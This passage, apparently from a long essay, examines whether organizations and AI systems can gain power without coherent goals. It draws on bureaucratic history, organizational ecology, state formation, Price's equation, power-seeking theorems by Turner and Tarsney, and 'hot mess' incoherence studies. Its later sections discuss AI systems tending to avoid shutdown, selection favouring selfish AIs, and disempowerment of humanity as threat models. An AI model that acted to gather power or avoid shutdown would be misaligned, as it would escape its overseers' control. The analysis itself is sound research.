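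Interior did much worse in Carpenter's account. It handled public land, patents, pensions and relations with Native Americans through offices that had little to do with one another. Many of its staff owed their jobs to politicians, and frauds in the sale of public land damaged its reputation. Its Reclamation Service had good engineers, but it built irrigation projects that cost far more than it had promised, and many settlers couldn't pay their share. In 1914 Congress took closer control of the service's spending.

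It is often hard to tell whether politicians are deferring to an agency or getting what they want. Rural delivery was popular with voters, so congressmen had a good reason to support it whatever they thought of the Post Office. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald (1999) found signs that early routes went to districts where Republican congressmen needed help with re-election. Carpenter can answer that farmers wanted the service so badly because the Post Office had already shown them it worked. Both explanations may be true. The food law is better evidence for Carpenter's view, since Wiley spent years building support for it against strong opposition.

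These expansions were more deliberate than anything the East India Company's directors did in the eighteenth century. Wiley and Pinchot each knew which powers they wanted, but each sought them for his own bureau, and their department had no common plan. Wiley often clashed with the secretary of agriculture, James Wilson, and resigned in 1912.

Carpenter's comparison with Interior suggests that unity helps within a bureau, where people who share the same training and stay for many years can build a reputation together. It is less clear that a more unified department would have gained more, because a secretary with more control might have stopped Wiley's campaign before it succeeded. But the department's divisions also reduced the power Wiley had won. In 1908 Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of scientists who overruled Wiley on several preservatives, and Wilson sided with the board.

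### Controlling what an organization needs

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik proposed in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), covers all these cases. Every organization needs things that other people control, such as money, materials, customers or legal permission, and those people can use that need to influence it. A bakery depends heavily on its miller if it can't bake without flour, the miller can sell to whomever he likes, and no other miller is nearby. The theory predicts that organizations will try to reduce such dependence or gain control over its source. The bakery might buy the mill, give the miller a seat on its board, find a second supplier or lobby for cheaper imported flour.

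The East India Company depended on Indian rulers for permission to trade and on silver to pay for cloth. Taking over Bengal's taxes greatly reduced its need for both. The Tennessee Valley Authority needed local and congressional support, so it gave the region's land-grant colleges a say in its decisions. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture depended on Congress for money and legal powers. They couldn't control Congress, but they won over farmers, women's clubs and other groups whose votes or goodwill congressmen needed.

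An organization that gains control over one thing it needs often comes to depend on something else. Once the Company controlled Bengal's taxes, it had to pay an army and meet the British government's demand for £400,000 a year, and within seven years it needed a loan from Parliament. The theory also explains more about what organizations will try than about what they will achieve. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski (2005) found that American companies were more likely to merge when their industries depended heavily on each other, but less likely when the dependence was one-sided, presumably because the stronger company had little reason to give up its advantage. The organizations that would gain most from controlling a supplier may therefore be the least able to do it.

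An organization can do all this without a single mind that notices what it lacks. Pfeffer and Salancik, like Cyert and March before them, thought of organizations as coalitions, and argued that power inside them tends to go to whoever deals with the most pressing need. Their 1974 study of the University of Illinois found that departments that brought in more outside grants had more influence over the university's budget. Something similar probably happened in the East India Company. Once most of its income came from taxes, it depended on the soldiers and tax collectors who secured them, who also had the most to gain from another conquest.

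## How competition favours organizations that gather power

Clive, Wiley and Pinchot all wanted something, and their organizations gained power as a result. But organizations can also become more powerful on average when nobody in them is trying. If weak ones close more often than strong ones, the survivors will be stronger on average than the original group, even if none of them has changed. This is selection, a change in a population because some members survive or leave copies more often than others. Selection could answer the critic who thinks only a unified agent can gain power, because it works even if no member has a plan.

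### Survivors that look like maximizers

Economists usually assume that firms maximize their profits, although managers rarely know enough about the future to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could still predict a good deal, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their managers intended.

Armen Alchian gives the example of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has filling stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might praise their foresight. If the fuel were moved to another road, the travellers stranded on that road would set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed route.

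The same thing can happen when wages rise, even if no employer adjusts his workforce. Firms that already used few workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine.

Surviving organizations needn't be very good at what they do, since they only have to beat the competitors they have. They may also be lucky. Alchian illustrated this with a game from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

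Alchian used the coin-tossing game to show that long success doesn't prove skill, but it also illustrates how resources protect whoever has them. The leaders who remain after ten years are typically thousands of tosses ahead, so even a bad year is unlikely to eliminate them. Their lead, which they built up by luck, protects them as cash reserves protect a company.

Competition doesn't always favour power. Alchian's firms survive by making profits, so power helps them only if it makes them more profitable. A company that uses its influence to keep rivals out of its market will probably last longer. But if managers spend a company's spare cash on bad acquisitions, it gets bigger and less profitable, and competition should eventually remove the company, or at least the managers, though this can take decades if the company is rich enough.

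### Replacement instead of change

Alchian thought firms could also adapt, mainly by copying each other. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that organizations adapt easily. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they argued that strong inertia makes it more useful to study competition and selection among organizations than adaptation within them. A company is hard to change because it has invested in particular buildings and machines, its departments have struck bargains they don't want to reopen, and its customers expect what they got last time.

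In American video rental, for example, Blockbuster had thousands of shops and started renting films by post, but it went bankrupt in 2010. Rentals moved from shops to the post and then to the internet largely because Netflix grew.

Hannan and Freeman later argued that selection itself produces inertia. Customers and officials prefer organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did, which is easier with fixed routines. Change can also be dangerous. *Research*, Hannan's summary of his work, describes a study of nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Those that changed their basic terms of employment suffered serious disruption and were more likely to fail.

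Hannan's work also provides some evidence that resources protect organizations. In 1983, he and his colleagues found that organizations become less likely to fail as they age, and many later studies agreed. But in 1994, Barron, West and Hannan studied records of New York credit unions and found that, among those of the same size, older ones were more likely to fail. The older ones had looked safer because they were bigger. This is what we would expect if growth made organizations safer, but it doesn't prove that it does, because size may partly be a sign of good management.

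The claim that replacement matters more than adaptation is weaker than it once looked. Singh (1990) noted that testing it was one of the field's two main activities. Some researchers came to think that changes within existing organizations matter just as much. Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that organizations take time to open, change and fail, so the ones we see today may not be the ones competition would eventually leave.

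### War, taxes and clerks

States compete through war as well as trade, and a defeated state can lose everything. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) described how this competition built the states of Europe.

A lord who wants to defeat his neighbour needs soldiers, weapons and food. He takes them, or the money for them, from the people he controls. To do this regularly he needs tax collectors, accountants and courts, and he has to deal with local nobles who have armies of their own. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the English nobility, and from the 1620s Cardinal Richelieu had the castles of rebel lords in France destroyed. A ruler who succeeds has more revenue and fewer rivals at home. He can then raise a bigger army, conquer more territory and tax that as well.

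Borrowing sped up the cycle. After losing Milan in 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants to continue his war against the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the French national debt had reached 300 million francs. Borrowing for war had raised it to about 3 billion, or eighteen years of royal revenue, by the time Louis XIV died in 1715.

The results differed from place to place. Brandenburg-Prussia had few people and wanted an army to match its larger neighbours', so it built an enormous bureaucracy to raise one. England had plenty of trade, which costs less to tax than land, so it managed with a smaller tax administration.

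Tilly thought that none of these rulers meant to create a national state. They wanted to beat their rivals, and the ministries and tax offices were by-products. Ten years earlier he had put more weight on their intentions. First Things' *State-formation* quotes his 1975 account of how state-makers imposed their wills "through centuries of ruthless effort". The two accounts are compatible, since a king can work ruthlessly to raise his next tax without foreseeing what the tax office will become.

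War selected among states, because a state that neglected it was likely to disappear. Tilly thought that fewer national states generally came out of each large war than had entered it. He counted about five hundred independent political units in Europe in 1500 and twenty-something four centuries later, figures that First Things repeats. He acknowledged that his 1985 essay brought "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

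### The long life of small states

Using data on every European state from 1100 to 1790, Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, found that the typical state stayed small throughout and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. These findings count against the view that war favoured large states, since small ones should then have become rarer as armies grew and artillery improved.

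Abramson argues that before the French Revolution, rulers could hire soldiers, so money mattered more than population. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. Small states flourished where trade had produced rich towns, and large ones formed where it hadn't. Small states might also have helped towns grow, so Abramson needed something that affected towns but not politics directly. He used random changes in temperature that made some areas better for growing cereals. Where these changes encouraged towns to grow, more small states appeared.

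The result depends partly on what counts as a state. Abramson includes any unit that could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation. By this standard the German cities of Worms and Lübeck were states, although they belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. Many of the Empire's smallest members probably survived because its law protected them and their big neighbours stopped one another from taking them. Still, a theory that war eliminates small states has to explain why so many of them survived for so long.

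The historian David Reynolds, quoted in the blog post *In 1800, Europe comprised some five hundred political units* (2022), dates Europe's five hundred political units to 1800 instead of 1500 and counts about twenty by 1900. If he is right, nearly all of the decline happened after Abramson's data end. Napoleon and the larger German princes abolished more than a hundred small German states in 1803 alone, and by 1871 Italy and Germany had each become one country. By then, mass conscription had given large populations a military advantage that money couldn't easily match. War may therefore have favoured large states much as Tilly thought, but mostly in the nineteenth century.

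In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt gave more weight to trade and organization. Kingdoms competed with city-states and leagues of cities such as the Hansa, which dominated trade in the Baltic. A king could standardize coins, weights and laws, and make treaties that bound his subjects. The Hansa found both difficult. If a member city refused to pay its share, the most the league could do was expel it, as Abramson also notes.

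Spruyt's account is evidence that unity matters to power, because the kingdoms that outlasted the Hansa came closer to having a single decision-maker. But the Hansa was a serious power for centuries without one, and it defeated Denmark in a war that ended in 1370.

Anna Grzymala-Busse, in *Sacred Foundations* (2023), traces much of European state formation to the medieval Catholic Church. She argues that popes deliberately helped to keep Germany and Italy divided by fighting the Holy Roman emperors and supporting their enemies. Rulers elsewhere copied the Church's courts, record-keeping and methods of choosing representatives. In her account, kings learned much of their administration from clergy before the wars Tilly studied.

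### Conquest before and after 1945

In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted roughly 200 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. About a third of them died, most by force. Half the countries on a map of 1816 have since disappeared.

Hardly any state has been destroyed by force since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out the following year. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported.

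She also found that states caught between two rivals were especially likely to die, as Poland did in 1939 when Germany and the Soviet Union divided it. For those states, location may have mattered more than how hard they sought power.

If selection among states once favoured power, it has done so much less since 1945, because a state can now survive with very little. Tilly noticed that postwar states could get weapons from a richer ally instead of building up the means to make or buy them. Somalia had no working national government for most of the 1990s, but no neighbour annexed it.

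### Mearsheimer, Waltz and the rational state

Many scholars of international relations explain power-seeking without selection. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states and can protect them from each other.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
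4. Survival is the main goal of great powers.
5. Great powers are rational and think strategically about how to survive.

Suppose two great powers would both be content to live in peace. Each can see that the other has an army, but not what it will want in ten years, and neither has anyone to call for help if it is attacked. Each is safest if it is stronger than the other, so both arm, and each treats the other's new weapons as a reason to get more. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense, and that they are safest when they dominate their own region, as the United States dominates the Americas.

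Mearsheimer's theory applies instrumental convergence to states, since countries with very different goals all find power useful for survival. But his fifth assumption treats each state as a single rational actor, so his theory, like Omohundro's chess robot example, can't show that a system without a single mind would seek power. Mearsheimer also assumes that states want to survive, whereas Bostrom argues that agents would want to survive because it helps them achieve their other goals.

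Kenneth Waltz says in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that his theory doesn't require all states to be rational. Some do better than others through intelligence, skill or luck, and the rest either imitate them or fall behind. Waltz borrowed from economics the comparison between states and firms in a market, and his states resemble Alchian's travellers. A government whose departments quarrel constantly can still survive if it ends up with enough soldiers and allies.

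Waltz's version supports the argument from organizations better than Mearsheimer's does, but the support is limited. He still assumes, at least as a simplification, that states want to survive. He also admits that few states die compared with firms, so competition must shape states mainly through imitation. And he thinks too much power is dangerous because it frightens other states into joining forces. Napoleon's France conquered most of Europe before a coalition defeated it, and Germany lost two world wars to coalitions. Competition may therefore favour states that are strong enough to deter an attack but not so strong that everyone unites against them.

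### How fast selection works

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how far selection moves an average. In its simplest form, the change in the average of some trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. A second term corrects for descendants that differ from their parents:

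Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)Δz]

Here z is an organization's trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between its successors and itself. A bar or E means an average over all the organizations.

Suppose there are 100 firms. Half spend 20 percent of their profits on buying rivals, and half spend 40 percent. The firms that spend 40 percent do better, so more new firms copy them. All the old firms then close.

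| Share spent on buying rivals | Old firms | Successors | Successors' share with perfect copying | Successors' share with 10% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 50 | 60 | 40% | 31% |
| Average or total | 100 (average 30%) | 100 | 32% | 30.2% |

The big spenders spend 10 points more than the average and leave 1.2 successors each, 0.2 above the average of 1. The others spend 10 points less than the average and leave 0.2 fewer successors. The covariance is therefore 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, and if successors copy perfectly, average spending rises from 30 to 32 percent.

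With 10 percent copying, successors keep a tenth of the difference between their parent and the average. Successors of big spenders spend 31 percent, and the others spend 29 percent. The correction term is −1.8, so the average rises by only 0.2 points, a tenth as much.

The gap widens in the next generation. If the payoff to each extra point of spending stays the same, the average reaches almost 34 percent with perfect copying. With 10 percent copying, it changes by less than 0.01 points, because the firms now differ so little that competition barely favours one over another.

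### Do corporations evolve?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Price's equation to argue that corporations don't evolve the way living things do. He accepts that they compete, die and sometimes produce offspring. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a company can't copy its chief executive when it spins off a subsidiary. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't build on anything that happened more than four generations ago.

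DNA is copied far more faithfully, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage therefore has time to spread over 768 generations, whereas companies have had perhaps ten. Another gene that depends on the first can then arise, which is how evolution builds something as complicated as an eye.

Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies. He compares this to the way short-lived stars are missing from the night sky. The surviving stars last longer, but new stars don't inherit whatever made the old ones last, so nobody should expect stars to have elaborate machinery for burning slowly. When a company has a complicated and useful feature, somebody probably thought of it.

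Yudkowsky is probably right about complicated features, but gathering power doesn't require many of them. Keeping profits in reserve, buying a competitor and making friends in government are simple policies that managers think of on their own, so selection only has to make them more common. A commenter on his post similarly argued that if a tiny self-copying machine lost the circuit that makes it stop, a single step of selection could have dramatic results.

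Companies and states can also pass on their traits without offspring, most simply by surviving and growing. A company that survives another year has kept most of its rules, and if it has doubled in size, twice as many people work under them. When Prussia annexed the kingdom of Hanover in 1866, it brought Hanover under Prussian administration, so Prussia's institutions spread without a new state having to copy them. Price's equation covers such cases if z describes the rules each person lives or works under, instead of describing each organization.

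Mergers work the same way, and listed companies disappear through mergers far more often than through bankruptcy. But buyers and conquerors don't always impose their own methods. When the Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, they kept much of the existing bureaucracy and its examinations.

Imitation can spread a trait even faster, because nobody has to wait for an organization to fail. Alchian regarded imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and innovation as the counterpart of mutation. Some copies are much more accurate than others. A McDonald's restaurant follows a detailed manual and closely resembles thousands of others, but a manager who copies a rival firm from outside may reproduce its offices and slogans and miss whatever made it profitable. The economist Sidney Winter criticized Alchian on these grounds. If a firm succeeded by accident and nobody knows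 which of its habits helped, other firms can't reliably learn from it.

States copy each other too. Tilly quotes the political scientist George Modelski, who argued that rivals of the leading powers built similar states, either to defend themselves or because they had seen the model work. Peter the Great, for example, rebuilt Russia on the Dutch model.

Copying and conquest weaken Yudkowsky's objection, but they also depend on human aims. Peter copied the Dutch because he wanted what they had. A critic can therefore say that selection among organizations relies on ambitious people at nearly every step. But selection doesn't require any of them to intend the overall result, or the organizations they lead to have one consistent set of goals.

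### Selection among AI systems

Selection could make AI systems more inclined to gather power if the systems differed in that inclination, if those that gathered more power survived or left copies more often, and if the copies inherited the inclination. Large effects would require many rounds of selection.

Copying is the easiest condition to meet. A computer can duplicate a program exactly, which no company can do with a successful subsidiary. But exact copying can prevent selection. Yudkowsky points out that if self-copying machines are all identical, and errors can't pass to the next generation, there are no differences for selection to act on. The same would largely be true of a million copies of one AI system, at least until people modified them or they began to learn different things.

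Whether power helps a system spread depends largely on who copies it. If customers avoid systems that ask for more access than they need, selection will work against power-seeking, much as dog breeders have made most dogs less aggressive than wolves. But if a company runs many versions of a trading program and keeps whichever earns most, without checking how, and the programs with more money and more access to other systems tend to earn more, the company will unintentionally end up with programs that are good at getting both.

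In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI systems will outcompete those that hold back, and that the AI systems that spread will tend to be selfish. The strength of this pressure depends on how much business a company loses by being cautious. A company that loses a little can stay cautious, but if it goes bankrupt, less careful rivals will take over its customers. The pressure would be stronger still if AI systems could earn money and pay for their own computers, because they could then use their resources directly to make copies of themselves.

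Selection takes time, however, so it would explain little about a sudden takeover. If one system gained control of most of the world's computers within a few weeks, competition would have had little time to shape its behaviour, which would have to come from its design or training.

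## Whether gaining power requires coherent goals

When an organization or AI system gains power too quickly for selection to explain, its own choices must be the cause. Critics of instrumental convergence suspect that these choices must be coherent, meaning that an observer could explain them as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. Computer scientists have proved theorems about which decision-makers tend to stay in operation, and other researchers have investigated whether capable systems are coherent.

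### Why most goals favour staying alive

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating fruit and avoiding ghosts. Suppose that if Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, but we don't know which is worth what, so there are six possible ways to assign the points. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so going right is best twice as often as going left.

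Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) generalized this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal agent follows the plan with the highest total reward, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. The result compares every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. If one move leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another move leads to, entering the larger region is optimal under at least as many shuffles as entering the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, which makes it about the smallest possible region, so avoiding it is optimal under most shuffles.

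They also defined the power of a state s, in a formula that Thorstad sets out:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight future rewards get. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still do rather than what it already has. States that are good starting points for many different goals, such as having a large bank balance, score highly.

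This theorem applies only to an agent that sees its whole situation and always finds the best plan. No ministry or firm does that, so the theorem can't refute the claim that only a perfectly coherent agent would seek power.

### Decision-makers that someone can redirect

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that choices are optimal. They asked only whether a decision process is retargetable, meaning that changing the goal put into it can redirect its results.

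Write θ for that goal, or for any other setting that steers the decision, and p(X | θ) for the chance that the decision-maker ends up with an outcome in the set X. Let A contain only death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. The process is retargetable from A to B if there is a fixed way of shuffling θ, called φ, such that:

whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

For a Pac-Man who maximizes points, φ can swap the points he gets for dying with the points he gets for eating the cherry. If he preferred death before the swap, he prefers the cherry after it.

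By the theorem, if a process meets this condition, at least as many of the shuffled versions of any θ favour B as favour A. The proof uses φ to pair each setting that leads to death with one that leads to survival. No two settings share a partner, so those that lead to death can't outnumber those that lead to survival. If n different shuffles give such a pairing and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

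Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a chooser that picks death whatever θ is. It fails the condition because p(A | θ) is always 1, so no shuffle of θ can redirect it. A chooser that ignores θ and picks one of the three outcomes at random meets the condition trivially, because it has a two-thirds chance of survival under every setting and so never needs redirecting.

A group can meet this condition, and so have the tendency that the theorem describes, without having a mind or a consistent ranking. Anna, Ben and Carla, the directors whose majority preferences ran in a circle, would meet it. Here θ consists of their three rankings and the order in which the chair puts the options to a vote. If the company closes under some θ, swapping "closure" and "growth" everywhere in the rankings and the voting order makes it grow instead, because majority voting treats all options alike.

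Turner and Tadepalli were mainly interested in AI. They speculated that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people can direct a general-purpose system at many tasks.

### Four futures for an agency

Suppose an agency has four possible futures: it closes, stays as it is, doubles its budget or takes over a neighbouring agency's work. There are 24 ways to rank them, and closure comes first in 6. An agency that always got its first choice would therefore continue under the other 18 rankings, or 75 percent.

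Now suppose the agency follows its ranking only 70 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four futures at random. If its first choice is to continue in some form, its chance of continuing is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 92.5 percent. If its first choice is closure, the chance is 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 percent. Averaged over all 24 rankings, it continues in 75 percent of cases, the same as an agency that always follows its ranking or one that always picks at random.

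Coherence makes no difference to this average because three of the four futures involve continuing, and the calculation counts options but leaves out effort. In the calculation, the agency only has to pick a future, whereas a real agency that wants to double its budget has to draft plans, win over legislators and fight off rivals. Few people would describe an agency that chooses by tossing coins as seeking power.

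Coherence starts to matter if the same choice comes up every year and closure is permanent. The table assumes the agency's ranking stays the same for ten years.

| How the agency chooses | Continues after one choice | Still open after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows its ranking | 75% | 75% |
| Follows its ranking 70% of the time | 75% | 34% |
| Always picks at random | 75% | 6% |
| Three offices pick at random, and it closes only if all pick closure | 98% | 85% |

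The agency that follows its ranking 70 percent of the time does much worse over ten years than over one, because a single mistake can get it shut down. This supports the critic's claim that only a unified agent sticks to a plan long enough to gain power.

But an agency can also last without sticking to any plan. An agency run by three offices that choose at random is about as incoherent as an organization can be, yet it has an 85 percent chance of lasting ten years because all three must choose to close it. American agencies with a basis in statute have a similar protection, since the House, the Senate and usually the president have to agree to abolish them. Real offices don't choose at random or independently of each other, so the figure is only an illustration. The same rule would also block growth, because the three offices would rarely agree on that either, so it explains how incoherent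 organizations survive better than how they expand.

### An army, a firm and an agency

Most armies are fairly easy to redirect. Tens of thousands of officers who had served the tsar fought for the Bolsheviks in the Russian civil war, some of them under threat. Most goals a government might have give it a reason to keep an army, because it can't conquer a neighbour or guard a border without one. But some governments want no army, and Costa Rica's abolished its army after a civil war in 1948.

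An army that refused to disband whatever the government wanted would also meet the condition, for the same trivial reason as the random chooser, because no setting would favor disbanding. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish an obedient army from one that obeys nobody, although the difference matters greatly to the rest of the country.

A new owner can redirect a firm. Berkshire Hathaway was a struggling New England textile company when Warren Buffett took control of it in 1965. He used its cash to buy insurance companies and other businesses, and in 1985 he closed the last of its mills. The company's rules for choosing directors and spending money worked as well for insurance as for cloth. They would also have let him sell everything and shut the company down. Berkshire had many possible futures because it was retargetable, but Buffett had to make fairly consistent decisions for decades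 to reach this one.

Whether an organization is retargetable depends on who is trying to redirect it. An agency tied to one statute comes closest to the stubborn chooser. In 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation to sell off the assets of failed savings institutions, and set a date for it to close. If θ is what the agency's head wants, no change in θ could have kept it open past that date. But Congress could redirect the agency by amending the law. In 1993 it moved the closing date a year earlier, and the agency closed at the end of 1995.

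### Does counting goals predict anything?

Thorstad aims his objections at the 2021 theorem, but he thinks many of them apply to its successors. One is that a theorem about avoiding shutdown is much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent with a lot of power in the theorem's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but gave little argument for this.

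Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on the number of states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can do harmless things such as counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If most agents really would go, the danger is easy to remove. But a sophisticated agent might notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

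The example of the four futures has the same weakness. An agency can close by merging with another, losing its functions one at a time or being abolished outright. If we list these as three separate outcomes, closure in some form comes first in half of all rankings instead of a quarter, even though the agency itself hasn't changed.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but he would rob her if someone swapped the values he puts on these outcomes. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates far more wicked versions of him, but he is no more likely to be wicked, because he didn't get his values from a random shuffle.

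Organizations don't get their goals from a random shuffle either. Many shuffles of a fire brigade's goals would produce a brigade that preferred to let houses burn, but towns don't set up brigades like that. So Thorstad's objection works against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It does less damage to the argument from organizations, which requires only that a system can gain power without being coherent. But the theorem counts a random chooser as tending towards power, so it can't show that incoherent systems are good at gaining it.

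### Power worth paying for

In Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. Suppose position X offers every lottery that position Y does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose X than Y.

He proves a stronger result for cases where X extends the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might. In those cases, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will strictly prefer X and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it normally has better options too.

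Many positions can't be compared in this way. Suppose there are four outcomes again, and one position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. Another position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agency that only wants to avoid closure should take the first position, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of closure. A founder who wants only one particular outcome should take the second, because a chance of 1/2 is better than 1/3. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

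He thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope for that much and seeking power is risky. Nearly every organization in history has been in that situation.

Tarsney's proofs assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, so they cover only agents with one consistent ranking of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers incoherent decision-makers but does not address effort. Neither result shows that an incoherent system would work hard to gain power, so evidence for that has to come from real systems.

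### A survey of hot messes

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, or, as he put it, the more of a "hot mess" it is. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans.

To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and human institutions. Five scientists, including one of those four, ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis. Within each category, including organizations, the smarter one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended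 to judge it.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and its sample was tiny. The participants had similar backgrounds and gave opinions instead of measuring anything. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He had explained coherence in several ways, asking both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A spy agency with complicated aims might score low on the first measure and high on the second. People may also mistake plans they can't follow for a lack of plans, which would make any clever organization look incoherent from outside.

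Even if the survey is right, incoherent organizations may still be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein himself said that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. Suppose a small firm has a capability of 10 and uses 80 percent of it coherently, while a large firm has a capability of 100 and uses 30 percent. The large firm wastes far more, but its effective capability is 30, nearly four times the small firm's 8.

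Multiplying in this way treats the incoherent part as useless, which isn't always true. An army and a navy that compete for money may waste much of it, but both add to the power of the state. Departments can also oppose each other, which is worse than wasting effort. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested a more objective test for organizations, based on estimating how much of their money, staff or time goes to things unconnected with their mission. He wasn't sure how to count time spent on fundraising. This matters a lot for the question of power, because an agency that spends half its time defending its budget might count as very incoherent even though it pursues money quite consistently.

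### Do capable AI models make random mistakes?

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to measure incoherence in AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A and a model answers C every time, all of its error is bias. If its answers are scattered among B, C and D, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

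The researchers tested models available in the summer of 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among answers to the same question, errors were more incoherent in the longer answers, which were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

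The effect of a model's size was less clear. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were slightly less consistent, but the data were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

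Averaging several answers reduced the variance, and second opinions and committees may do the same in an organization. But Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical when actions are hard to undo. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argued that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that results from such models are weak evidence about superintelligent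 ones. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepted the finding about longer reasoning but argued that the measure lumped together failures with different causes and remedies.

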